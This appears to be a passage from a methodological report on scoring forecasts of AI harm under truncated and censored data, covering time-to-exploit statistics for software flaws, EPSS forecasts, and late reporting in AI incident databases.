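| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven is near the bottom of the expected range, and the results no longer show signs of unexpectedly fast progress. The analyst concluded that forecasters had, if anything, been too confident that things would happen, but the evidence for this is thin. Two of the five questions in the "at least 75%" group resolved, and according to comments on the site, one more perhaps should have. Three out of five would look much less like overconfidence. The three that resolved in the "under 25%" group are hard to interpret because those forecasts could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 25%.

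Counting the other 34 questions as failures would have been the opposite mistake. With only seven successes out of 41, the forecasters would have seemed to expect events far too early, even though they had given most of those questions less than a 25% chance of resolving by that point.

The same analyst looked at 41 resolved AI questions that asked whether something would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of these events would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening was 2.5%. The analyst did not correct these results for selection, believing that it affected only the date questions. Lehmann's argument applies to yes-or-no questions too, but here a correction could only strengthen the result. Removing a question that resolved "yes" early lowers the number of events that happened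 by one and the expected number by less than one, so the shortfall grows. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions at once.

### Scoring every forecast up to a common cut-off

The comparison of expected and actual totals was possible because forecasters had given a probability for every date. Such forecasts also let an analyst compare individual forecasters before the last deadline. Robert Taggart and two colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology explain how in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*.

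The analyst picks a cut-off τ, measured from the day of each forecast, and replaces the time of the event, t, with min(t, τ), whichever is smaller. If τ is ten years, an event after three years stays at three. An event after 14 years becomes ten, and so does one that never happens. The analyst then scores each forecast only up to τ:

S = ∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the event happen by time s?" The integral adds up these Brier scores from the start to the cut-off. Lower scores are better, and the score is in years if time is measured in years.

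Suppose forecaster A thinks that a certain kind of AI attack has a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, and forecaster B thinks the hazard is 0.1. A therefore gives it a 63% chance of happening within two years, and B gives it 18%. If two years pass without an attack, the score for a hazard h is

∫₀² (1 − exp(−hs))² ds

This comes to 0.34 for A and 0.02 for B. Suppose instead that the attack comes exactly three years after the forecasts and the analyst sets τ at ten years. Each forecaster then gets a penalty in the first three years for the probability they gave to an earlier attack, and another in the remaining seven for the probability they gave to a later attack or none. A scores 0.84 + 0.05 = 0.89 and B scores 0.07 + 2.07 = 2.14.

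The analyst could calculate A and B's ten-year scores as soon as the attack happened. But doing this in a set of forecasts would bring back surprisingly-early bias. For a fair comparison, every forecast in the set needs the same τ and must be at least τ old.

The score should be truncated for events that have happened as well as for those that haven't. Taggart and colleagues show why by simulating 10,000 products that fail after three random stages. The best forecaster knows how long the first two stages will last and has the right probabilities for the third. A pessimist knows just as much but expects the third stage to take half as long as it really does. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If an analyst applies the ordinary, untruncated score to only those products, the pessimist gets 0.24 and the best forecaster 0.32, where lower is better. Including the surviving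 products isn't enough to fix this. Another published score, which uses the full formula for failed products and the truncated one for the rest, also ranks the pessimist first, in this case after two months. With the truncated score for all products and a τ of six months, the best forecaster gets 0.23 and the pessimist 0.28.

Applied to forecasts about AI harm, the faulty scores would favour whoever expected the harm soonest, whether or not they had good reasons.

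### How little one event can settle

After two quiet years, A's score is about 15 times B's, but the evidence for B is much weaker than that ratio suggests. Scores measure how far each forecast was from what happened, and a bad forecaster can easily be closer by luck. Two quiet years had a 37% chance if A was right and an 82% chance if B was right, so they favour B by only 2.2 to one. An attack after exactly three years would favour A by only 1.5 to one.

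Suppose A's hazard is exactly right and τ is two years. B still gets the better score if the attack takes more than about 1.64 years, which has a 44% chance of happening. An analyst would need about 17 independent events of this kind to reduce B's chance of getting the better total score to 5%, and more if the events tend to happen together.

Chance affects scores even in larger sets. In a review of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus found that its community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. The reviewers then simulated the outcomes many times, assuming each forecast gave the true probability. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

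Truncated scores work well when there are many cases, even if the event doesn't happen before the deadline in most of them. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would reach flood levels within the next seven days, using eight locations and 665 issues of the forecast. In more than 81% of cases, minor flooding did not occur within the seven days. The systems' average scores for minor flooding still differed clearly, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours (p = 0.031). Nobody has hundreds of comparable forecasts for an AI disaster. For common harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, a forecaster could produce them by making a separate forecast for each of several hundred banks.

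### Median dates and average dates

Many forecasters give a single date instead of a full curve. An analyst can score that date fairly at an early cut-off if it is a median or another quantile, such as the date by which the event is 90% likely, but not if it is a mean.

Suppose the cut-off τ is ten years, and two forecasters both see a 90% chance that the event happens within that time, spread evenly. For the remaining 10%, one expects the event in year 20 and the other in year 50. Their medians are identical, at about 5.6 years, because the cumulative probability passes 50% before the cut-off and beliefs about later years don't affect that point. Their means are 6.5 and 9.5 years. Although both means fall within the ten years, they differ only because the forecasters disagree about what happens after year ten, so no observation before then can favour one over the other. Taggart and colleagues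 prove that no scoring method based on the truncated data can reliably reward forecasters for stating their true mean.

A quantile that falls after the cut-off causes no such trouble. Both forecasters would put the 95% date after year ten, and the analyst records each as "after ten years". For a median, the score is half the distance between the forecast and the event, with both capped at the cut-off τ. If the event hasn't happened after ten years, someone whose median was five years scores 2.5, while someone whose median was 15 years and someone whose median was 80 both score zero.

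This capping can hide real differences between forecasters. In the simulation with 10,000 products, two forecasters of unequal skill gave dates by which each product was 90% likely to have failed. With a τ of six months, their capped dates were the same in about 97% of cases. A run with 500,000 products was enough to tell the forecasters apart, but 10,000 were too few.

### When follow-up varies from case to case

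A common τ works well if everyone made their forecasts at about the same time. If the forecasts started in different years but share one data cut-off, some will have been followed for much longer than others, and setting τ to the shortest follow-up would discard most of the data.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) lets each case have its own cut-off, c. If the analyst knows c for every case, including those whose event has already happened, the score is the same as before with c in place of τ. Suppose A and B made forecasts about one company in January 2023 and about another in January 2025, and the data cut-off is in January 2027. The analyst scores the first four years of the earlier forecasts and the first two years of the later ones, regardless of when in those periods an attack happened.

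Sometimes the analyst doesn't know how long a case would have stayed under observation if the event hadn't happened. The framework then averages the score over the possible cut-offs:

S = ∫₀^y F(s)² ds + δ ∫_y^∞ [G(s)/G(y)] (1 − F(s))² ds

Here y is the time of the event or the end of observation, whichever came first. δ is 1 if the analyst saw the event and 0 if not. G(s) is the probability that observation lasts beyond time s, so G(s)/G(y) is the chance that a case under observation at y would still be under observation at s. Later times get less weight because fewer cases would still be under observation.

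The analyst has to estimate G separately from the forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues tested an existing method that calculates its weights from the forecast being evaluated. In three of their four simulated settings, one version of that method ranked a wrong forecast first and the true probabilities second. Their own scores ranked the true probabilities first in all four settings.

All of this assumes that the end of observation is independent of the event, once we allow for what the analyst knows about each case. A calendar date fixed in advance automatically meets this condition, but other cut-offs may not. One of the paper's examples uses data on kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when the patient leaves the unit or dies. Patients who are sicker than their records show may be more likely both to develop the injury and to die before anyone detects it. Knowing exactly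 when observation ended for each patient doesn't solve this problem.

The assumption could easily fail for AI misuse. Suppose several companies published regular counts of attacks carried out with their models, but tended to stop when the counts were about to rise. Each company's record would end just before its worst period. An analyst who treated those endings as unrelated to the attacks would score forecasters who expected few attacks too favorably. Jonkers and colleagues point out that the size of such a distortion generally can't be worked out from the same data. The analyst would need outside evidence, such as attack reports from the victims.

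### Skill beyond the cut-off

Suppose a third forecaster, C, agrees with B that the hazard is 0.1 a year for the first two years but expects it to jump to 0.6 after that. B gives the attack a 63% chance of happening within ten years, and C gives it more than 99%. With a τ of two years, B and C get exactly the same score whatever happens. The score is proper, so neither can gain by misstating their beliefs about those two years, but their beliefs about the other eight don't affect the score. B and C would still tie if they were scored on a thousand such attacks.

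A forecaster can lead at a short cut-off and fall behind at a longer one. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster knows how long two of the three stages will last but expects the third to take three times as long as it does. Another knows only how long the first stage will last but has the right probabilities for the other two. With a cut-off (τ) of six months, the overoptimistic forecaster leads by 0.38 to 0.44. With a cut-off of 12 months, the less informed one leads by 0.92 to 0.94. Both rankings are correct, because the first forecaster is more useful for a decision about replacing a product in month four and the second is more useful for planning for month ten.

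Much of the disagreement about AI harm, like the one between B and C, concerns how fast the danger will grow as AI improves. The LEAP panel places a quarter of its probability for a major harm event before January 2032, so an analyst who scores the panel then will be unable to test the other three quarters.

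## Software flaws that are exploited long after disclosure

There are no past AI disasters against which to check the LEAP panel's long-range forecast, but attackers have exploited thousands of software flaws, and public databases have a date for nearly all of them. Analysts therefore use these data to test another forecast, that AI will help attackers exploit flaws sooner after disclosure. The records begin before language models could write attack code, so it should be possible to compare exploitation before and after that point. This comparison is difficult because attackers exploit some flaws within hours and others only after years, and most of the slow cases among recently disclosed flaws haven't happened yet.

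### How a flaw gets its dates

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, which gives the maker time to write a fix, or patch. Disclosure is the moment the flaw becomes public. Most disclosed flaws get a standard identifier, such as CVE-2022-40684, from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme. Far fewer enter catalogues of "known exploited vulnerabilities", or KEVs, which list flaws that attackers have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the best-known catalogue, and the security company VulnCheck runs a larger one.

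Time to exploit is the time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first, and such a flaw is called a "zero-day".

Disclosure dates depend on policy as well as on events. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, gives software makers a deadline before it publishes. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that this deadline will be 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. If the team discloses a flaw on the last day allowed, and attackers first use it 45 days after the team reported it to the maker, the time to exploit, measured from disclosure, is −15 days under the 60-day deadline and +15 days under the 30-day deadline, even though the attackers took 45 days in both cases.

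### The claim of a collapse

The most widely quoted figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the site's median time to exploit was 771 days for flaws from 2018, 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024. The site projected that the median would reach one minute in 2028.

Google's figures for mean time to exploit, measured from the release of a patch, have also fallen. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives them as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the −7 means exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

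VulnCheck's figures are less dramatic. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. For 28.96% of them, the evidence dated from on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifier. The code in VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* shows that VulnCheck groups them by the year they entered its catalogue. A 2019 flaw that attackers first used in 2026 therefore counts towards 2019 in the Clock and 2026 in VulnCheck's figures. As a result, the Clock's recent years contain no slow cases.

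### A fall without faster attackers

The Zero Day Clock includes only flaws with a confirmed attack, about 1.5% of all those published since 2018. *The Signatories*, which contains the Clock's notes, acknowledges that recent figures are biased downward. Flaws that nobody has exploited yet aren't in the dataset, so the problem is right truncation, not right-censoring as the notes call it.

To see how much this matters, suppose attackers never change. In every year, the delays of the flaws they eventually exploit follow the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 1,000 days and a median of 693. If the analyst has followed a year's flaws for T days, only delays shorter than T are in the data, and their median is

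m = −1000 × ln(½ × (1 + exp(−T/1000)))

With eight years of follow-up, the median time from disclosure to first exploitation, among flaws exploited so far, is about 641 days. With one year it is 166 days, and with 60 days it is 30. Because newer flaws have had less follow-up, plotting these medians by year of disclosure would show a steep fall, and a curve fitted to them would predict near-instant exploitation soon. At 60 days, an analyst has seen exploitation of only 6% of the flaws that attackers will eventually exploit.

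Real delays are distributed differently, since attackers exploit many flaws on or before the day of disclosure. The last two columns below assume that a quarter of each year's flaws are exploited that early and that the rest follow the same exponential distribution as before. The observed figures come from Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, which describes an audit of 11 May 2026. The calculation assumes that every flaw appeared halfway through its year (for 2026, halfway between 1 January and the audit). "Zero-day share" includes flaws exploited on the day of publication, as it does in the Clock.

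| Year of CVE | Exploited flaws | Median delay, observed | Zero-day share, observed | Median delay if attackers never changed | Zero-day share if attackers never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% | 364 days | 26% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 days | 22% | 346 days | 27% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 days | 23% | 321 days | 27% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31% | 286 days | 29% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 34% | 237 days | 31% |
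| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% | 171 days | 34% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48% | 83 days | 40% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% | 0 days | 55% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 days | 68% | 0 days | 84% |

Truncation can account for the most alarming rows, 2025 and 2026. We should expect a median of zero and a zero-day share above 50% for those years even if attackers had not improved since 2018. The 2026 row is also based on only 44 flaws.

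Missing slow cases can't account for the middle of the table. Analysts had followed the 2023 flaws for almost three years, long enough for many slow cases to appear, and the median delay was still 5.3 days. A different assumed distribution would change the last two columns, but a comparison of counts doesn't depend on one. Half of the 273 exploited flaws from 2018, or about 137, had a delay of 771 days or less. For 2023, about 250 flaws had a delay of 5.3 days or less. Missing slow cases can't explain why the records contain more fast ones. Either attackers became faster or the records of fast attacks improved.

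Readers of the Clock can easily mistake an effect of truncated data for a change in attackers' behavior. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* describes a chart of how many flaws remain unexploited over time, and reports that for 2026 "zero remain unused once past the six-week mark", compared with about 24% for the year before. The chart includes only exploited flaws, so each year's curve has to reach zero eventually, and the curve for a year only a few months old has to reach it within a few months. The vast majority of flaws published in early 2026 still had no known attack after six weeks.

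### Whether missing slow cases can make an average negative

By August 2026, the Clock's mean for the year's flaws had dropped to −23 hours. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, accepts that recent figures are biased downward, but argues that the bias "can only pull a number toward zero" and "cannot manufacture a negative one". On this view, the mean might change as slow cases arrive, but it would stay negative.

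This is true of a single flaw, because waiting longer doesn't change when an attack happened. It isn't true of an average. Take 100 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit: 30 of them 20 days before disclosure, 30 of them ten days after it and 40 of them 700 days after it. The mean is

(30 × (−20) + 30 × 10 + 40 × 700) / 100 = 277 days

After 60 days of follow-up, the 40 slow flaws are missing, and the mean of the other 60 is

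(30 × (−20) + 30 × 10) / 60 = −5 days

The same attackers therefore have an average delay of nine months or of minus five days, depending on when somebody looks.

The Clock's trimmed mean can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure. The Clock drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of values, so a few extreme cases can't drag the average below zero, and Gerlach concludes that the bulk of the distribution must have moved to before disclosure. But in the example, the trimmed mean is still −5 days after 60 days, although attackers used only 30 of the 100 flaws before disclosure. For the full set, it is 270 days. Once attackers reach the slow flaws, the first such case makes the ordinary mean positive, and the fourth makes the trimmed mean positive.

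As Gerlach says, a negative average proves that attackers exploited some flaws before disclosure, but it doesn't show how many or whether the number is rising. The actual mean for 2026 has already changed sign once; it was +2.4 days in the May audit.

The same doubt applies to Google's mean of −7 days. If Google groups flaws by the year of disclosure, a mean for 2025 published in 2026 must leave out nearly all of that year's flaws that take a long time to be exploited. Kutscher doesn't explain how the flaws are grouped.

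### Dates that come too late

So far, the delays have been taken as correct. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined where the dates used to calculate them come from. Using data as of 3 November 2026, they combined several catalogues with reports of attacks from other sources and found 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation.

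In 2,389 cases, the evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days. The middle half of these delays ran from 28 days to 3.6 years. The evidence clearly came before disclosure in only 69 cases, by a median of 4.3 days. These counts exclude cases where both dates fell on the same day and their order was unclear. They also exclude dates on which a catalogue added a large backlog at once.

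The median of 298 days doesn't refute the Clock. It pools flaws from all years, so it can't show a trend, and most of the dates behind it are too late. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 are the day on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and somebody must have seen the attack before that. Only 875 are first-hand detections, nearly all of them by honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks on themselves. The gap between attack and listing can be long. runZero, another security company, found that widely available attack tools often exist days, weeks or even years before CISA lists a flaw.

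Using listing dates makes delays look longer, by an amount that depends on the habits of the people who keep the catalogues. Truncation makes delays look shorter, but its effect depends on the age of the flaws, so the two errors don't cancel predictably.

Small decisions about what counts as exploitation had large effects. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first found 458 flaws exploited before disclosure. But one data feed had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, which accounted for 40% of all their exploitation dates. After they corrected this, 86 of the 458 remained. Another catalogue had filled in missing dates with the CVE's publication date, and treating those as real exploitation dates would have raised the final count from 69 to 157.

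Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn against using one mean for all flaws, because it mixes two populations. Exploitation before disclosure depends on secret knowledge, while exploitation afterwards depends on how fast attackers learn from public information and how slowly victims install patches. A change in the mix can move the mean even if neither group gets faster. They therefore report negative delays (exploitation before disclosure) and positive delays (exploitation after it) separately.

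### What the Clock counts

In the blog post *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho makes related objections to the Clock itself. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the Clock's sources, but the main points are easy to check.

When Jericho reviewed Zero Day Clock, the site defined the delay it measured inconsistently. One page measured the time to "confirmed exploitation" and another the time until a confirmed exploit "becomes available". An exploit is attack code, which can exist for months before anyone attacks with it, or never be used at all. An earlier version of the site counted published demonstrations of an attack as the end of the delay, and set negative delays to zero when calculating medians. The May 2026 version requires a confirmed attack before it includes a flaw, but still takes 19% of its dates from a database of attack code, mainly for flaws published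 before 2022.

The starting date is also doubtful, because the Clock measures from the publication of the CVE entry, which can come long after the flaw became public. Jericho's most extreme example is CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. If an attack comes after the real disclosure but before the CVE entry, the Clock wrongly records a zero-day. This may partly explain why the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024 when Jericho looked, while VulnDB listed 89. The Clock also counts every same-day case as a zero-day, although the attack may have come a few hours after publication.

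Hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, and this is the most important objection to the trend. CISA's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws. Suppose attackers exploited a flaw one week after its disclosure in July 2018, but the only surviving date is the day the catalogue opened. The delay would then appear to be more than 1,200 days. The same error could add at most ten months to the delay for a flaw disclosed in 2021. The Clock's dates of attack code are meant to fill this gap, and only 7% of its dates come from CISA's listings, so the error for a typical flaw is surely smaller. But the error lengthens the delays recorded for early years, while truncation shortens those for recent years, and both effects make the line on the chart steeper.

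The Clock discards any flaw exploited more than 180 days before publication, on the assumption that the date is wrong, but some such dates are right. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study that found 18 flaws that had been exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Leaving out such flaws makes the Clock's averages less negative, which weakens the support for its own thesis.

A redesign of the Zero Day Clock in September 2026 fixed much of this. One chart now follows every year's flaws for the same length of time, 90 days, and others compare an unfinished year only with the same months of earlier years.

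### Evidence that attacks really are faster

AI may still have had an effect. People can certainly produce attacks more cheaply than before. Gerlach describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used AI to generate more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw for about $50. Criminals have the same tools. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit used by an attacker that Google believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, but Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

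Attackers also exploit many flaws soon after disclosure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers hit 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within 30 days. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A company that takes a month to install patches is in danger whatever the historical trend. These figures can't establish that trend, because they come from different sensors and cover only flaws that attackers exploited.

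VulnCheck may have the best evidence of recent acceleration. Garrity reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to the flaw's appearance in the catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Truncation doesn't cause this drop, because VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of listing. But an increase in new CVEs could. The number published was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, so attackers had more young flaws to target. A larger share of attacks would then involve young flaws even if attackers took just as long to exploit each one.

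Growth in the number of new flaws can greatly lower the median delay. Suppose again that all delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000 days. If the number of new flaws is the same every year, the median delay among flaws first exploited this year is 693 days. If the number has long grown by 25% a year, the median is 430 days, because recently published flaws make up a larger share of those first exploited this year. Steady growth would lower every year's median equally, but a sudden jump in publications, such as the one in 2026, makes the median fall from its earlier level.

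Other figures suggest little change. Garrity found that the pattern of delays in 2025 was "highly consistent" with that in 2024, and the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell in early 2026. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and see the number stabilising. Their count makes attackers less likely to be the main cause of the rise in the Clock's zero-days, from about 50 for 2018 to about 300 for 2024. Kutscher, whose company investigates breaches for its customers, doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

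The decline in the Clock from 2018 to 2023 is therefore probably partly real and partly due to better record-keeping, and nobody has separated the two. Most of the decline also came too early for AI to have caused it. The observed median had already fallen from 771 days to 68 for flaws from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

### Comparing flaws after the same number of days

A fair test takes all disclosed flaws, including those nobody has exploited, and measures the share that attackers exploited within a fixed period after disclosure, such as 30 days. It leaves out any flaw with less than 30 days of follow-up. This is the same remedy as the common cut-off τ for scoring forecasts.

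In the example with unchanging attackers and a mean delay of 1,000 days, about 3% of the flaws that attackers will ever exploit are exploited within 30 days. This share is the same for flaws from 2018 and 2026, so a chart of it would correctly be flat. In the example with 100 flaws, the share is 60% whether the analyst looks after 60 days or three years. If AI made attackers faster, the share would rise, and we would know within weeks.

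Garrity's report uses a method close to this test. It groups flaws by the half-year in which they were published and counts how many entered VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days. The count was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The 2026 count could still rise a little, because flaws published in late June had been followed for less than 31 days when the half-year ended.

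The number of quick attacks was therefore almost constant while the number of flaws grew sharply. Going by Garrity's other figures, about 35,000 CVEs appeared in the first half of 2026, and around 0.6% of them entered the catalogue within 31 days. In a typical half of 2025, the share was around 0.8% of about 24,000 CVEs, so attackers did not speed up by this measure.

The share has its own weakness, because the number of CVEs depends on who files them. The redesigned Zero Day Clock warns that published records have grown partly because more organisations can issue identifiers, and its headline chart does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. Adding thousands of trivial flaws to the denominator can lower the share even if serious flaws are more likely than ever to be exploited. Splitting the flaws by severity helps. Over the Clock's fixed 90-day window, attackers exploited 270 of every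 10,000 flaws rated critical and 92 of every 10,000 rated high. An analyst could track only the critical flaws from year to year, provided that the rating standards don't change.

Unequal follow-up also makes it harder to judge AI-discovered flaws early. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% ratio for all flaws in the first half of 2026. But the 1.4% is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited, including old ones, divided by the number of newly published CVEs. The 1.3% is the share exploited within a fixed group of flaws, many of which had been public for only a few months. Because the 1.3% can only rise while the 1.4% stays fixed, their similarity in July is little evidence of which kind of flaw is more dangerous. Garrity acknowledges that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, but concludes that AI discovery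 has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

### A forecast with a 30-day window

An Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score is the modelled probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within a fixed period of 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker*. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores and updates them daily.

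Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a score of 2% on 1 September. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers should exploit about 20 of them by 1 October. Every flaw gets the same 30 days, and unexploited flaws stay in the sample as "no", so neither truncation nor surprisingly-early bias arises. An attack on 5 October comes too late for this forecast but counts for the one published on 10 September, whose window runs until 10 October.

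As with the bank fraud, the data cut-off should come later than the end of the window, to allow for late reports. This works only if the catalogue gives the date of the attack. If a flaw is listed in November with only a listing date, a judge cannot tell whether attackers first used it before or after 1 October.

Scores like these could reveal faster exploitation soon after it began. If AI made attackers faster and the model behind the scores hadn't yet adapted, attackers would exploit more flaws within 30 days than the scores implied, month after month. An analyst would need the scores as they stood on the first day of each window, because a score updated after an attack would already reflect it.

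An analyst learns little about slow attacks from a short window. A flaw with a constant 1% chance of exploitation every 30 days has an 11.5% chance over a year, so a low 30-day score isn't a reason to leave it unpatched. The 30-day result also cannot show whether attackers abandon old flaws or return to them after five years. To learn about slow attacks, an analyst has to add longer windows, such as one year and three years, and wait until 2027 and the end of 2029 for the answers on 2026 flaws.

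### Three weeks of attacks on OpenEMR

A recent case shows how much the answer can depend on the day and the catalogue. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. More than 100 CVEs for it came out in November 2026, many of them in two batches that VulnCheck published on 8 and 13 November. VulnCheck also set up decoy servers running the vulnerable software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived on 9 November and that attackers exploited five of the flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignments.

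Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, but these used only six of the new flaws, along with two from earlier in the year. The decoys recorded no attacks using the other new flaws, which made up more than nine in ten. A median time to exploit calculated on 10 November would have been less than a day, but it would have left out every flaw without an attack. Citing it as proof that the time to patch had vanished would have given any clinic running OpenEMR a fair warning, but would have been misleading as a description of the flaws as a whole.

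An analyst who relied on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would have reached the opposite conclusion, because on 4 December it still listed none in OpenEMR. Even the 30-day test was not yet due, since the first batch reaches 30 days on 8 December and the second on 13 December. A careful judge would then wait for late reports before comparing either batch with the flaws of earlier years.

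## AI incidents that reach the databases late

Late reports also change the count of AI incidents, sometimes long after analysts have drawn conclusions from it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its total for 2023 was 123 in the first published counts and 149 about a year later. A prediction that the database would list more than 140 incidents for 2023 would have been judged wrong in early 2024 and right in 2025.

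### How an incident gets its date

The AIID's editors build their records from public sources, mostly news articles. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish "reports", the individual sources, from "incidents", the events they describe. Each incident gets one record, however many reports describe it. An incident must be a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm, or nearly did, and the harm must be more than an ordinary inconvenience. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

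The AIID's editors date an incident to when the harmful event happened, or to when the harm began if it went on for some time. If they can't establish either date, they use the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. In the invented bank fraud, the theft happened in November 2026 and the press reported it in June 2027. The AIID would date it to November 2026 but could not add it before June 2027, so a count of 2026 incidents made before then would leave it out.

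Incidents can enter a database years after they happen. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 incidents that the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026, including twelve dated before 2025. In one, from October 2023, a couple in Ottawa lost C$177,023 to a scam that used a deepfake of Elon Musk. Another, involving deepfake campaign videos from the February 2020 Delhi election, entered the database almost six years later.

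An incident can reach a database late because nobody has published a report about it yet, or because the editors haven't yet added a published report. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* describes a chart of reporting lag that covers only the first delay, from the date of the incident to the publication of the first report. The chart understates that delay when the editors had to use the first report's date as the incident's date, because the lag is then zero.

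Some incidents have no clear date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, when the harm ended, and whether the scandal should count as one incident or as one for each family. If editors changed their minds about such questions, the yearly totals would change even though the editors had learned of no new harm.

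### Counting events and counting news

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that automatically collects news in many languages. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, compares it with the AIID. The AIID's human editors produce better records but work more slowly, and their coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID's 362 for the whole of 2025.

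The OECD's monitor and the AIID count different things. OECD's *AI-Enhanced Phishing Attacks Cause Surge in Cybersecurity Incidents Globally* (2024) is a single entry in the monitor that groups several news articles about the use of AI in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away information). One article reports that email attacks rose by 222% in 2023. The monitor labelled the story an incident partly because the harm was "documented with statistical evidence". Under the AIID's rules, a statistic about a trend is normally an "issue" rather than an incident, because it does not identify a particular event.

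The articles in that entry date from February 2024, but the attacks in the statistic happened in 2023. If the monitor assigns incidents to the month of the news, an old event reported this month raises this month's count. This keeps the counts for recent months from being artificially low, but they then measure publicity more than harm. The AIID's count is better suited to judging a forecast about harm in a particular year, provided the judge waits for late entries.

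### Surfshark's falling quarters

Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) shows what can happen when an analyst doesn't wait for late reports. The privacy software company took data from the AIID on 16 January 2024 and counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents for the four quarters of 2023. It suggested that companies were "starting to implement measures to prevent such incidents". Its headline gives a total of 121, but the quarters add up to 123, which is also the total in Reuel (2024), *Responsible AI*, a chapter of that year's AI Index.

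Surfshark took its data at least nine months after the first-quarter incidents but only a few weeks after those from late December, so the later incidents had less time to reach the database. This right truncation can produce a fall like this even if the number of incidents is constant. A year later, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, an increase of 56.4%. That implies a revised total of 149 for 2023, which is 26 (21%) more than the earlier count.

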